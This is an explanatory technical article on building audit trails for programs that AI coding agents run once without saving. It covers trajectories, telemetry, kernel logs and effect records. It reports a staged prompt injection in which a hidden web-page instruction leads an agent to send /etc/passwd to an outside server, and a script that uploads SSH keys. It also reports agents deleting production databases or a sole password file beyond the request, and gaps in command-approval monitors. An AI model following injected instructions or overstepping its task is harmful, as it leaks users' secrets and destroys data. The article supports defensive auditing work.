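# Audit trails for code that AI agents run once and never save

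## How agents run code without saving it

AI coding agents are language models that can read files, run commands and make changes on a computer, usually at a person's request. During a task, an agent often writes a short program, passes it straight to an interpreter (the software that executes a language such as Python), reads the output and goes on to the next step without saving the program. The program may run for less than a second, but it can still read customer data, delete files, start other programs or send data to a remote server. Because there is no saved file to inspect afterwards, an audit trail has to use records from the software around the agent and from the operating system.

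### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

An agent here is a language model that acts in a loop. It chooses an action, reads the result and uses that result to choose the next action. A model by itself only produces text, so it needs software to carry out the actions and return the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this software the agentic harness. In its own product, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model may chain dozens of actions together, and the user can interrupt at any point.

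A tool call is one action that the model requests from the harness, such as reading a file or running a command in the shell (the program that accepts typed commands and runs them). In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they ranged from having no tools to having 37 kinds of action. In all the agents where the model chooses its own steps, the tools cover the same four abilities: reading, searching, editing and executing code. The most minimal of the 13, mini-swe-agent, does everything through a single tool that runs a shell command. Each command runs in a new shell, so a variable set in one command is gone by the next.

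Execution is the ability that matters for ephemeral code. A tool that runs shell commands will also run any program contained in a command. Whether the agent asks to list a directory or run fifty lines of Python, the harness receives one tool call containing one string of text.

The harness usually keeps a log of the session's messages, tool calls and outputs, called a trajectory. In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) analysed 29,260 trajectories from a single developer's agents. They contained 462,448 tool calls, an average of about 16 per trajectory.

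### Processes and system calls

Once the harness has passed on a command, the operating system runs it in a process. A process is a running program with its own memory and ID number. Any process can start another, called a child process. When an agent runs a Python program through a shell tool, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts Python, and Python may start further programs, so a single tool call can produce a small tree of processes.

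Two of the ways a process can receive text from outside are command-line arguments and standard input. Command-line arguments are the words that follow a program's name when it starts. In `gzip report.txt`, the argument is `report.txt`. Standard input is a stream that the process reads while it runs, and its text may come from a keyboard, a file or another program's output. The process prints to a matching stream, standard output, which the harness normally returns to the model.

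A process can work on its own memory, but for nearly everything else it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, which starts processes and controls the disk and the network. Each request to the kernel is a system call. On Linux, `openat2` opens a file, `connect` opens a connection to another machine and `execve` runs a new program. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) monitors these three calls, among others, to follow what an agent does on a machine. Python needs the kernel to open `orders.csv` whether its instructions came from a saved script or from a string that nobody kept.

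### What counts as an ephemeral program

An ephemeral program is passed directly to an interpreter, without a program file in between, and is never saved as a program afterwards. It still counts as ephemeral if the trajectory contains a copy, because the trajectory is a log and no interpreter runs the program from there. Monperrus uses the term "ephemeral probe" for nearly the same thing, a program that an agent pipes to an interpreter and never saves. Such programs made up about a quarter of the code lines in that developer's trajectories.

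Agents have two common ways of running code without saving it. One is to pass the code as a command-line argument, as in `python3 -c 'print(2 + 2)'`, where `-c` makes Python execute the text that follows. This suits one-liners, because longer programs usually contain quotation marks that clash with the ones the shell needs around the argument.

For longer programs, agents tend to use a heredoc, a shell notation that passes all the lines up to a chosen end marker to a command as standard input. This also meets the definition. Some shells briefly hold the text of a long heredoc in a temporary file, but only for their own use, and nobody has saved a program. Python's argument list contains all of the code with `-c` but none of it with a heredoc. If the end marker is in quotation marks, the shell passes the text on unaltered. Otherwise, it first fills in anything that looks like a shell variable,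 so the program that runs may differ from the one in the tool call.

A temporary script that the agent or its user deletes after one run fails the test, because it was briefly a file. *Single-Use Software* (2026), an essay on the personal blog tianpan.co, opens with a fifty-line script that an agent wrote to reconcile two CSV exports (tables stored as plain text). The blogger ran it once and deleted it, and the whole process took ninety seconds. Anyone who looks the next day will find no code to read, as with a heredoc, but a tool monitoring the disk could have copied the script before it was deleted.

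The fourth case is a cell in a live notebook session. A notebook is a document of code blocks, or cells, that a user or an agent runs one at a time in an interpreter that keeps running between them. A cell goes straight to the interpreter, and often nobody saves it, but it falls outside the definition because it is a fragment of a program. It can use values that earlier cells left in memory, and a reader who has only its text may be unable to work out what it did. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a video game, in which four player agents ran 2,839 JavaScript programs during one session and each program could use values stored by the one before it. Those programs were more limited than most, since they could not start processes or write files. In both arrangements, the interpreter is already running when new code arrives, so the start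 of a process does not mark the start of a new piece of code.

### An example program

Suppose that a user asks an agent to send the current order totals to the company's reporting site. The agent makes one tool call, with this shell command in it:

```
python3 <<'EOF'
import csv, json, os, subprocess, urllib.request
amounts = [float(r["amount"]) for r in csv.DictReader(open("orders.csv"))]
with open("/tmp/s.json", "w") as f:
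    json.dump({"orders": len(amounts), "total": sum(amounts)}, f)
subprocess.run(["gzip", "/tmp/s.json"], check=True)
body = open("/tmp/s.json.gz", "rb").read()
urllib.request.urlopen("https://reports.example.com/upload", data=body)
os.remove("/tmp/s.json.gz")
print("done")
EOF
```

The first and last lines belong to the shell, and the nine between them are the program. It adds up the orders, writes the count and the total to a small file, compresses that file with gzip (a standard compression program), uploads the compressed copy and deletes it. Its effects, in order, are these:

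1. Python reads `orders.csv` in the working directory.
2. Python creates `/tmp/s.json` and writes the summary to it.
3. Python starts gzip as a child process, with `/tmp/s.json` as its argument.
4. gzip reads `/tmp/s.json`.
5. gzip creates `/tmp/s.json.gz` and writes the compressed summary to it.
6. gzip removes `/tmp/s.json`.
7. Python reads `/tmp/s.json.gz`.
8. Python connects to `reports.example.com` and sends the compressed summary.
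9. Python deletes `/tmp/s.json.gz`.
10. Python prints "done".

The list leaves out some housekeeping, such as the library files that Python loads and the lookup of the site's network address, but it is still longer than a quick reading of the code would suggest. For example, gzip deletes `/tmp/s.json` by default after making the compressed copy, although no line of the program removes the file. A reader who knows Python well but has never used gzip would expect it to still be there.

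After the run, both temporary files are gone and `orders.csv` is unchanged. The only lasting change outside the machine's own logs is on someone else's server, and the agent gets back one word of output.

### Why agents work this way

Agents write much of this code to answer quick questions. An agent repairing a library may need to know what a function returns for an empty list, or which columns a data file has. Running five lines of Python answers the question faster than reading the source, and the agent then has no further use for the code.

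*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,200 trajectories in which two harnesses, Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent, worked on software repair tasks. It focuses on cost, particularly the cost of scripts that an agent writes again almost word for word. Among the inline scripts that closely resembled an earlier one, between 81% and 93%, depending on the harness and model, only inspected something and printed it. In one task, Claude Code wrote four inline test scripts that shared 21 lines of logic, which accounted for about 7% of the task's cost. The percentages cover repeated scripts of at least five lines, so they may not hold for ephemeral programs in general, but the agents clearly have a habit of writing a probe, reading the output, dropping the probe and later writing a similar one because there is no file to go back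 to.

The other motive is tidiness, since a saved test script clutters the user's project until someone notices and removes it. Hu and colleagues quote an instruction built into Claude Code: "NEVER create files unless they're absolutely necessary for achieving your goal." Mini-SWE-Agent has no such rule. In Claude Code the repeated scripts were mostly inline, while agents under Mini-SWE-Agent also kept rewriting scripts as files. The instruction very likely has some effect, but this comparison does not isolate it because the two harnesses differ in other ways, such as their editing tools.

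A program that exists to answer a question can still change things. Monperrus describes an agent that had to find out what the messaging service Telegram returns when a program creates a channel. It ran a short Python program that created one and printed the response. The agent got its answer, and Telegram had one more channel. Nor do such programs stay on the local machine. When Monperrus picked past probes to run again, 16,074 dropped out because they needed the network, while 18,067 remained after all the exclusions. (That tally includes ordinary shell commands as well as inline programs.)

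Code review doesn't catch programs that agents run without saving. Software teams keep their code in a repository, which stores every version of every file, and reviewers look at a change when somebody proposes to add it. Automated checks, such as the security scans, dependency audits and licence checks listed by tianpan.co, also wait for code to enter the repository. An ephemeral program never does, so any team that works this way will miss it, however careful its reviewers are.

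Some harnesses check a command before it runs. Rombaut found that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, applies configurable rules to decide whether a tool call needs the user's consent, and that OpenAI's Codex CLI has a second model score the risk of each call from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 80. This kind of review may work well for a one-line command, but it is based on the command's text, before anything has happened. A user who approved the order summary could have foreseen step 6 only by knowing how gzip behaves, and could not have known whether the upload would succeed.

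tianpan.co draws a different lesson and would limit what a generated script can reach, by means of isolated environments, short-lived credentials and a watch on outgoing traffic. Limits of this sort reduce the damage a bad script can do. They are worth having with or without an audit trail. What the first two cannot settle is which of the permitted things a given script did: if the order program has permission to contact the reporting site, the permission by itself does not establish that it sent anything there, or what it sent.

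### What an audit trail is for

An audit trail lets someone who was not present establish later what was done, who did it and who requested it. A debugging log can be less complete, because a developer who watched the session can fill the gaps from memory. The reader of an audit trail may be a security officer, a customer whose order was in the file, or a colleague who finds months later that the reporting site holds a figure nobody recognises. These people have no particular reason to trust the developer's account of what happened, and even less reason to trust the agent's.

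For the order summary, an auditor first needs to establish that the program read `orders.csv` and sent a count and a total, rather than the full list of customers, only to `reports.example.com`. The question of who performed an action has several correct answers. gzip removed `/tmp/s.json`, but Python started gzip, a shell started Python, a harness started the shell, and the code came from an agent in a particular session.

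The request is often the hardest part, because instructions can come from sources other than the user. Zheng and colleagues staged a case in which a user asked an agent to download and build a C program. The project's README file pointed the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, which the agent followed by reading `/etc/passwd`, the machine's list of user accounts, and sending it to an outside server. If the audit trail had traced the request only to the user, investigators would have blamed the wrong person.

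## What the usual logs keep and lose

An ephemeral program leaves no source file, but another record may contain a copy of its text. The table lists what each of the usual records holds after an agent runs the order summary through Claude Code on a Linux machine.

| Record | Program text | Evidence about the run |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | None | None |
| Shell history | Usually none | None |
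| Trajectory | Complete | The output, "done" |
| Hook log, if someone has set one up | Complete | The output, if the hook saves it |
| Telemetry, switched on with default settings | None | Success, duration, size of input and output |
| Telemetry with tool details | Complete | The same |
| Kernel record of program starts, if switched on | Sometimes, in the shell's arguments | Python and gzip started |

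These records contain direct evidence of two of the program's ten effects: starting gzip and printing "done". A reader can work out most of the others from the code, but the code shows only what the program was meant to do.

### Version control and shell history

Git, a version control system, stores the files that someone commits. The order summary leaves `orders.csv` unchanged and puts its temporary files in `/tmp`, outside the project, so Git has nothing to store. If the program had changed a file in the repository, the next commit would contain the new version and the committer's name, but not the code that made the change.

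Much of the code that agents write never reaches a commit. In SWE-chat, a dataset of 6,000 coding sessions from open-source developers, 44% of agent-produced code survived into users' commits, according to the abstract as quoted on the blog of Kilo, a coding-tool company. The rest presumably includes drafts that somebody replaced, so the figure does not measure how much code was run once and never saved.

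Git may also keep a result without the program that produced it. In the Claude Code sessions that Monperrus studied, 2,900 of 24,957 edits to code and data files (11.6%) contained a name or number that had first appeared in the output of something the agent ran. When he paired each session with an unrelated one to see how often such matches arise by chance, the share was 0.12%. A colleague who later wonders where a constant in the repository came from will find the program that measured it only in a trajectory, if at all.

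Shell history doesn't help either. Bash, a common Linux shell, saves the commands a person types in an interactive session, but harnesses usually start the shell in non-interactive mode, where history is off by default. The history file would normally contain all eleven lines of the order summary if the user had pasted them into a terminal, but it contains none of them after the agent's run. An empty history is therefore not evidence that nothing ran.

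### The trajectory

Claude Code writes its trajectory to a plain text file in the user's home directory. According to Anthropic's *Claude directory*, this file receives anything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output. For the order summary, the file contains the whole shell command and the word "done". It doesn't contain the orders, because Python read `orders.csv` directly and printed nothing from it. If the agent had opened `orders.csv` with the harness's reading tool, the rows it read would be in the trajectory too.

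The output "Done" also makes it likely that the upload went through, although it does not show what the request contained. Python stops at an error that the program does not handle, so if the site had rejected the request, the last line would not have run and the trajectory would contain an error message.

A trajectory does not always contain the whole program. When a command downloads a script and pipes it into Python, the trajectory has the download address but not the script. When a command uses an unquoted heredoc, the trajectory lacks any values the shell fills in. Trajectories can also hold only part of a long output, and Monperrus had to leave 229 commands out of one experiment for this reason.

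By default, Claude Code deletes trajectory files after 30 days. The exceptions are files from sessions that the user started or last continued in Claude's desktop app, which it keeps until someone sets a limit. Users can shorten the period to a day, delete a project's trajectories with one command, or set a variable that stops Claude Code from writing them. The default is too short for a task that nobody questions until the next quarter.

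The company that runs the model may hold a second copy of the command. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a standard retention period of 30 days for both business customers and consumers, or five years for consumers who let the company use their data to improve its models. Organisations can arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing, but according to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, if a session is flagged for a policy violation, the company may still keep its inputs and outputs for up to two years.

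OpenAI's Codex also keeps session logs. Monperrus's corpus includes 673 of them, and SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of coding-agent traces, contains 264,670 shell calls from Codex and 158,610 from Claude. TraceLab's durations for Codex are in whole seconds, and about 41% of the Codex calls that ran a single program have a duration of zero. Such coarse timing makes it hard to tell which of several quick commands changed a file. The 30-day default applies to Claude Code, so an auditor has to check separately what a given Codex installation keeps and for how long.

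### Hook logs and telemetry

A hook is a user-defined command that the harness runs at a set point, such as before or after each tool call. A hook log exists only if someone has written a hook to keep one. Such a hook is an easy way to archive source code, because it can copy every shell command to a server that the harness does not clean up.

Hooks can also change a command before it runs, so a log written before the change would contain a program that never ran. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, Claude Code's telemetry may likewise hold one command in the event for the permission decision and a different one in the event for the finished call. An auditor should use the later event. Hooks also run outside the program. A hook that ran after the order summary would receive the word "done", and if it looked in `/tmp` it would find neither temporary file.

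Telemetry is the stream of events that a harness can send to a company's monitoring system. In Claude Code it is off until someone configures it. The default event for a finished shell command includes the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and how many bytes went in and out. It leaves out the command itself, which may contain passwords or other sensitive values. The event for the order summary would look much like one for any other short command.

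Another setting adds the command to the event in two fields. `full_command` contains all of it. `tool_input` covers every kind of tool but cuts each value at 512 characters and the whole field at about 4,000. The order summary's command fits, at 454 characters. If it were a few lines longer, a company that stored only `tool_input` would lose the end of the command, where this program uploads and deletes.

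Claude Code records command output only when another setting is on. It puts the output in a separate part of the telemetry, up to 60 KB by default, and only if the call returns without an error. If a program fails halfway, the monitoring system can still receive the error message through the tool details.

None of these settings adds a list of the files a shell command opened or the hosts it contacted. For a few versions, Claude Code sent a safety event that could include the number of network requests its sandbox had refused, without naming the hosts. Anthropic has since withdrawn it.

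People who share logs often remove more detail from them. TraceLab's public traces replace each command with a skeleton of program names and operators, and treat the body of a heredoc as data. The skeleton of the order summary would list only Python, omitting gzip even though it ran, because the call to gzip is inside the heredoc.

### The kernel's record of program starts

On Linux, an administrator can have the kernel record each program start together with the program's arguments. How much of an ephemeral program ends up in that record depends on how Python received it:

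| What the shell runs | What the record has for Python |
|---|---|
| `python3 -c 'print(2 + 2)'` | `python3`, `-c`, `print(2 + 2)` |
| `python3 - <<'EOF'` and the lines after it | `python3`, `-` |
| `python3 <<'EOF'` and the lines after it | `python3` |

Code given with `-c` appears in full unless the recording tool shortens it. The hyphen in the second row tells Python to read its program from standard input. Python also does this without the hyphen when no script is named.

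The log may still contain the heredoc in the entry for the shell that started Python. A harness that starts a new shell for each command commonly passes the command as an argument, in the form `sh -c '...'`. The shell's entry then contains the entire heredoc, while the entry for Python is a single word, so an investigator who searches only for Python processes will miss the code. If the harness instead keeps one shell open and sends it commands through standard input, neither entry contains the code.

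The record also has an entry for gzip with the argument `/tmp/s.json`, which is the only direct evidence in the usual logs that gzip ran. The record does not cover reading `orders.csv`, contacting the reporting site or deleting the compressed file, because these happen through other system calls after the processes have started.

### How much code the trajectories preserve

Only trajectories make it possible to count unsaved code. Between February and October 2026, Monperrus collected the trajectories of the agents he uses, from six harnesses on a laptop and two servers. Most came from his own harness, agentknit (16,068), and Claude Code (10,792). His program counted every line the agents wrote through a tool call and sorted the lines by where they went.

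Of 1,364,208 lines of code, 351,518 (25.8%) were in ephemeral programs. The October 2026 post *Ephemeral programs* counted a total of 1,362,883 lines in an earlier snapshot of the same corpus, less than 0.1% fewer.

The figure covers one researcher, working mostly on prototypes and mostly in Python, and the share may be very different for other teams. It counts lines, not programs, and a file that an agent rewrites in full counts again each time, which raises the total for saved code. Monperrus also excluded failed tool calls. That makes sense for his purpose of measuring what agents write, but an auditor would want them included, since a program that crashes on its last line may already have deleted a file or sent a message.

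The corpus also goes back further than Claude Code's default settings would allow. Some of the Claude Code commands that Monperrus later reran were more than 90 days old, so he presumably extended the retention period or kept copies elsewhere. With the default settings, a developer could have counted only the commands from roughly the last month.

### Whether saving the source would be enough

One obvious remedy is to save the source of every program an agent runs. This would take little storage. Even at 80 characters a line, all 351,518 lines would fit in about 28 MB. A well-kept trajectory already contains most of this source, and a separate archive would protect it from the 30-day clean-up. Logging the code inside the interpreter would also capture programs whose text in the trajectory is incomplete.

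The difficulty is that the same source can have different effects from one run to the next. An archive with an exact copy of the order summary would not settle which of these happened:

- An earlier run had crashed and left `/tmp/s.json.gz` behind. gzip refuses to overwrite the old file when it has no terminal to ask at, so Python stops with an error, `/tmp/s.json` stays on the disk and nothing reaches the reporting site.
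- The site received the summary but answered with an error. Python stops before the line that deletes the compressed file, so that file stays.
- The site redirected the request. Python followed the redirect and contacted a second host, which the source does not name.
- The working directory contained a file called `csv.py`. Python loaded it in place of its standard `csv` module and ran whatever was in it.

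In the first two cases, the error message in the trajectory would reveal the problem. The other two can end with "done", like a normal run. Even when the code works as intended, the source doesn't contain the total that the company sent, because that depends on what was in `orders.csv` at the time.

If the archive also included the data files, the replies from remote servers and the versions of the installed libraries, an investigator could reconstruct most runs. But the harness would first need to know which files the program opened and which servers it contacted, and it can't reliably get that from the source. Nobody reading the program would think to save `csv.py`, for example, even though it is an input. Finding the right inputs to archive requires observing the run, which is how an effect record is made.

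### Replaying 400 old commands

In an experiment described in his paper, Monperrus reran past commands from Claude Code sessions on his laptop, both ordinary shell commands and ephemeral programs. He compared the new output with the old to see whether what his agents had learned was still true months later.

Monperrus left out the commands that needed the network, along with smaller groups, such as 932 that stopped a process or controlled a service. He drew 400 at random from the roughly 18,000 that remained and ran each one twice in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a read-only file system, an empty temporary directory and no network. Before comparing the outputs, he made details that always change, such as dates and process numbers, uniform. Where the outputs still differed, he used a language model to judge whether the answer was the same and, if not, why. He agreed with all 20 of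 the verdicts he checked.

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| Same output | 61 |
| Different output, same answer | 17 |
| The world had changed | 31 |
| The replay environment could not answer | 110 |
| The sandbox blocked the command | 130 |
| Timed out | 29 |
| Working directory no longer existed | 22 |

Of the 219 commands that ran to completion, 61 (27.9%) gave the same output. In 110 cases, the replay environment lacked something the command needed, such as a credential, so those replays couldn't show whether the answer had changed. Of the other 109 commands, 78 (71.6%) gave the same answer as before, and older commands matched about as often as newer ones. The remaining answers changed because of upgraded tools and libraries, data files that had grown or changed, and edits to the code that the command was testing.

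For an auditor, the 110 failures matter almost as much as the changed answers, because rerunning those commands didn't recover the original results even though their text had survived. The sample excludes another 2,747 commands because they used temporary directories that had since disappeared. In many sessions, Claude Code offers agents such a directory for helper scripts and intermediate results. It deletes the directory together with the trajectory, and the operating system may clear it sooner, so a script saved there may disappear before the log that contains it.

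The experiment is weaker evidence about side effects, because it compared only what the commands printed. Two runs can print the same line and write different files. The design also removed most of the commands that an auditor would worry about. It excluded commands that used the network, and it counted a command as blocked if it tried to write to the read-only file system. The order summary would have been excluded at the first step because of its upload. The results do support the claim that rerunning the text of a command on a later version of the same machine often fails to reproduce even the printed output.

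Replay is also risky, because running the order summary again outside a sandbox would send the company's reporting site a second set of totals, computed from whatever `orders.csv` contains today.

### What the source adds

Source code is still worth keeping because it can show behavior that a single run didn't trigger. Suppose the order summary also had a rule to send the whole of `orders.csv` to a backup address if the upload fails. When the upload works, the program has the same ten effects with or without that rule. A complete record of its file, network and process activity would look harmless, but anyone reading the code would see that a brief outage could have exposed every customer's order.

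Investigators can also use the source code to work out what the program's effects mean. If a network log shows that the program sent about a hundred bytes to `reports.example.com`, they can read the code to learn that those bytes were a compressed count and total. They can also look for the same mistake elsewhere, for instance by searching a month of saved programs for any that add up the `amount` column without checking the currency.

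The code shows how the program would behave, which is good evidence of what the agent was trying to do, but the reason may be in the user's request or in a web page the agent had just read.

### An agent that must save its programs

*wasm-agent* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a prototype that makes ephemeral programs impossible. The agent has no shell and no Python. To run anything, it has to write a Rust program to a file, compile it to WebAssembly (a format for programs that run in a restricted environment), and start the result with a separate tool. The log therefore contains the source code in the tool calls that create and edit the file, followed by the compilation and the run.

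The design also limits what a program can reach, as tianpan.co recommends. A program has no network access and can use files only in directories that the agent names when it starts the run. The harness logs those names with the tool call. In one demonstration, the agent gave a program access to a single folder, where it read three fruit names from `input.txt` and wrote them in reverse order to `output.txt`. Monperrus argues that this makes side effects traceable with no extra overhead, because anyone can check the log to see what a run could have modified. With an ordinary shell command, the log has only the command's text, and there is no set limit on what the command could have affected.

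That helps in an investigation because it rules out everything outside the folder. Inside the folder, the log doesn't show what the program changed. If the sorting program had also erased `input.txt`, the log entry would still name the same program and folder. In the demonstration, the agent confirmed the result by reading `output.txt` afterwards, which checked only one file that it already knew about.

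The same gap appears when a program stops early. The prototype limits each run to a fixed number of instructions, 20 billion by default, and halts the program when it reaches the limit. Monperrus writes that this leaves nothing half-applied, which is true of a single instruction, but a program that has to update two files can reach the limit after updating the first. The source would show two updates, and the log would show that the program had permission to make both.

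The restrictions also exclude a lot of ordinary work. They rule out libraries that need a build script or have many dependencies, and Monperrus's answer for now is to choose simpler ones. The order summary could not run as written, because it starts gzip and contacts a website. The agent would have to compress the data within its own program, and someone would have to add a separate tool for the upload. A log of that tool's calls could then include the address and the data, which the usual logs of the original program omit.

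## What counts as a side effect

A side effect is anything a program does outside its own memory. Opening `orders.csv`, starting gzip and contacting the reporting site are side effects. What gzip then does also counts as part of the run, because the program started it. Adding up the `amount` column isn't a side effect, because the sum exists only inside the Python process until the program writes it somewhere. The definition covers only what happened in a particular run, not everything the program could have done.

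Side effects fall into three classes:

| Class | Operation | Object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Read, create, change, rename or delete | The file's path | Success or an error |
| Network | Connect, send or receive | The host and port | Connected or refused, and how much data moved |
| Process | Start or stop a program, or pass data to one | The program and its arguments, or a process number | Success or an error, and the exit code |

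In every class, the entry also needs a subject, meaning the process that acted, and a time.

Printing belongs in the process class because it passes text to another process, the harness. The harness then sends the text to the model, which often runs on another company's servers, so a program that prints a password may have sent it off the machine.

Some system calls (requests to the kernel) fit none of the classes. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) logs the system calls of an agent and every process it starts, but leaves out those that concern only the calling process, such as requests for memory or the time.

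### The five parts of an entry

Security researchers already describe events in much this way. *SAGA* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines a system event as a subject, an operation and an object, with the time and process number among its attributes. One of its examples shows why the result matters too. In a Windows log, the compression program WinRAR calls `CreateFile` on `IOC_09_11.rar`, and the paper describes this as WinRAR creating the file. But Windows programs also use `CreateFile` to open existing files, and Firefox had handled the same file about five seconds earlier, so WinRAR almost certainly opened an archive that Firefox had downloaded. A result field containing "opened" or "created" would have shown which happened.

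The log entries in AgentSpy have all five parts. The result also distinguishes failed attempts from successful ones, since an upload that the reporting site refuses has the same subject, operation and object as one it accepts. Failed attempts are worth keeping because an auditor would want to know that a program tried to open a private key, even if it failed and did no damage.

System calls can also show how far a program got before it failed. In one of Bühler and colleagues' test runs, an agent started a script meant to search Google Scholar, but it failed because a library was missing. The trajectory contained the command and an error message. The system calls showed that the script had read its own file and contacted no host, so no search query had left the machine.

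### Why reads belong in the record

Reading a file doesn't change its contents, but the read matters once data leaves the machine. The entry for the order program's upload doesn't show where the data came from, but the reads before it narrow down the possible sources. If the program opened `orders.csv` and no other customer file, the auditor can rule out the other customer files as sources.

Bühler and colleagues describe a malicious script that an agent is told to run, by an altered set of instructions, to refresh a cache. The script uploads the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other machines, and then does the checking that the task requires. The trajectory contains one successful tool call. The system calls show curl, a program for transferring data, opening a private key and then connecting to an outside server. Programs have good reasons to read SSH keys, and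 curl routinely contacts servers. These two entries are alarming because the same process read the key and then made the connection.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this pattern as a rule in Caper, their system for checking agents' commands. When a process sends data, Caper lists the possible sources, which are the relevant files that the same process read earlier. For the order summary, the list would correctly include `orders.csv`, but a reader could think the orders themselves were sent, when only a count and a total were.

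The rule can also miss a source. Suppose the program had used gzip to compress `orders.csv` directly and then uploaded the result. Python would never have opened `orders.csv`, so the rule would list only the compressed file. An auditor would have to check gzip's entries to see what the compressed file contained.

Leaks are a sizeable part of the harm that agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks with an identifiable operation, 44% involved writing files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. A leak can happen without changing any file on the machine, and it is harder to reverse than a deletion because restoring a backup doesn't make a leaked password secret again.

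### Lasting and temporary changes

Whether a change counts as lasting depends on when somebody looks. The order program's `/tmp/s.json` exists for a few milliseconds, but with the usual file permissions any other user of the machine could read it during that time.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It keeps a journal of the individual changes and shows the user the net result. In one of their examples, a folder `a` contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`. The agent empties `x`, writes new text into it, deletes `y`, renames `x` to `y`, creates a folder `c` and moves `a` into it under the name `b`. In the net result, the folder has moved, `x` is gone and `y` has changed. That is probably all the user needs to accept or reject the work, but only the journal shows that the agent deleted the original `y` and that the file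 now called `y` started out as `x`.

### Snapshot comparison and effect record

One way to find out what a program did to a machine is a snapshot comparison, which compares the machine's files before and after the run. Before the run, software computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the contents do. Afterward, it computes the hashes again and reports which files are new, missing or different.

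Comparing the snapshots taken before and after the order summary shows no changed files, even though company figures left the machine. `orders.csv` has the same hash in both, and the two temporary files existed only between the snapshots.

An effect record lists events while they happen. Later sections explain how software captures them inside the interpreter or at the kernel. For the order summary, with made-up times and process numbers and without the housekeeping, it would look like this:

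| Time (s) | Subject | Operation | Object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | python3 (4101) | Open for reading | `orders.csv` | Opened |
| 0.052 | python3 (4101) | Open for writing | `/tmp/s.json` | Created |
| 0.054 | python3 (4101) | Start process | `gzip /tmp/s.json` | Started as 4102 |
| 0.056 | gzip (4102) | Open for reading | `/tmp/s.json` | Opened |
| 0.057 | gzip (4102) | Open for writing | `/tmp/s.json.gz` | Created |
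| 0.058 | gzip (4102) | Delete | `/tmp/s.json` | Deleted |
| 0.061 | python3 (4101) | Open for reading | `/tmp/s.json.gz` | Opened |
| 0.140 | python3 (4101) | Connect and send | `reports.example.com`, port 443 | Connected, data sent |
| 0.310 | python3 (4101) | Delete | `/tmp/s.json.gz` | Deleted |
| 0.311 | python3 (4101) | Write | Standard output | 5 bytes written |

All ten effects are there, including gzip's removal of `/tmp/s.json`. Real programs can do much more than this one. In a run that Bühler and colleagues describe, the trajectory recorded a piece of inline code as a single action, but the system calls showed that the code connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of scholarly publications, to look up seven titles.

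The table doesn't include contents, such as the total that the program sent, so it would look the same if the total were wrong.

### When a snapshot is better

Suppose a different program changes the maximum discount in `config.json` from 10 to 100. The effect record shows that Python opened the file for writing, but it would contain the same entry if Python had changed a comment or written back the same contents. Hashes from before and after the write would show whether the contents changed, and saved copies would show the new discount.

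Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request didn't mention. Caper normally shows its approver, a language model that decides whether to allow a command, what changed inside small text files. With this information, 3 of the overwriting tasks ended in harm, compared with 10 without it. For deletions the figures were 5 and 4, which is no real difference. The approver can recognise a deletion from the missing file's path, but an overwritten file is still there, and only its size may look odd.

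Besides missing reads and temporary files, snapshots don't show who made a change, so a file that the user saved in an editor during the run looks like the agent's work. They also cover only the places somebody chose to include, and in 42% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, the harm reached outside the project folder. Using Git for the comparison reduces coverage further, because Git skips files that a project tells it to ignore, which often include those containing passwords.

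### Three hard cases

Suppose a program sends a database server a request to delete a customer's row. On the local machine, the program only opens a connection and sends data. The server deletes the row on a disk that the effect record doesn't cover. Under the definition used here, the request is the program's side effect, and the deletion is a consequence that an auditor has to confirm from the database's log.

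When an agent tells a remote server to delete data, the server might refuse the instruction or undo it a moment later, so an effect record that listed the deletion would claim something that no recorder on the agent's machine had observed. This may seem pedantic, since the deletion is what everyone cares about. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased PocketOS's production database and its backup in 2026. If the database is a file on the agent's machine, a recorder there can observe the change. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a command dropped three tables from a local database, and the report showed the file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB.

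A program can also schedule a later action, such as deleting a folder at midnight, and then finish at once. The change to the system's schedule is a side effect that happens during the tool call. The deletion is also a side effect, but of a process that the scheduler starts hours later. A recorder that stops when the tool call returns will miss the deletion, and so will a snapshot taken then. Even if the recorder keeps running, somebody has to link the midnight process to the original request.

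In the third case, a service makes the change. Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, has a background service that is normally running long before the agent starts. When a program asks Docker to delete stored data, the program only opens a local connection and sends a request, and the service deletes the files. A record limited to the agent and the processes it started would therefore contain the connection but not the deletion. A comparison of the whole disk would show the missing files but not who asked for their removal. To capture both the deletion and who requested it, the recorder has to cover the service as well.

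### Combining a shell log, an event stream and snapshots

Qu and colleagues set out to measure how often agents do more than a harmless request calls for. In one scenario, a user asks for a folder to be tidied, and the agent deletes the rubbish along with `.env.old`, the only copy of the production passwords. To catch such actions, they combine three sources:

- A shell log. They place stand-ins for commands such as `rm` and `curl` where the shell will find them first. Each stand-in logs the time, the arguments and the working directory.
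- The agent product's own event stream. This covers the built-in tools for reading and editing files, which don't go through the shell.
- Hashes of the files before and after each run, together with a full copy of the final folder.

Fixed rules then flag forbidden actions in this material. Because the material is saved, new rules can be applied to old runs without rerunning the agents.

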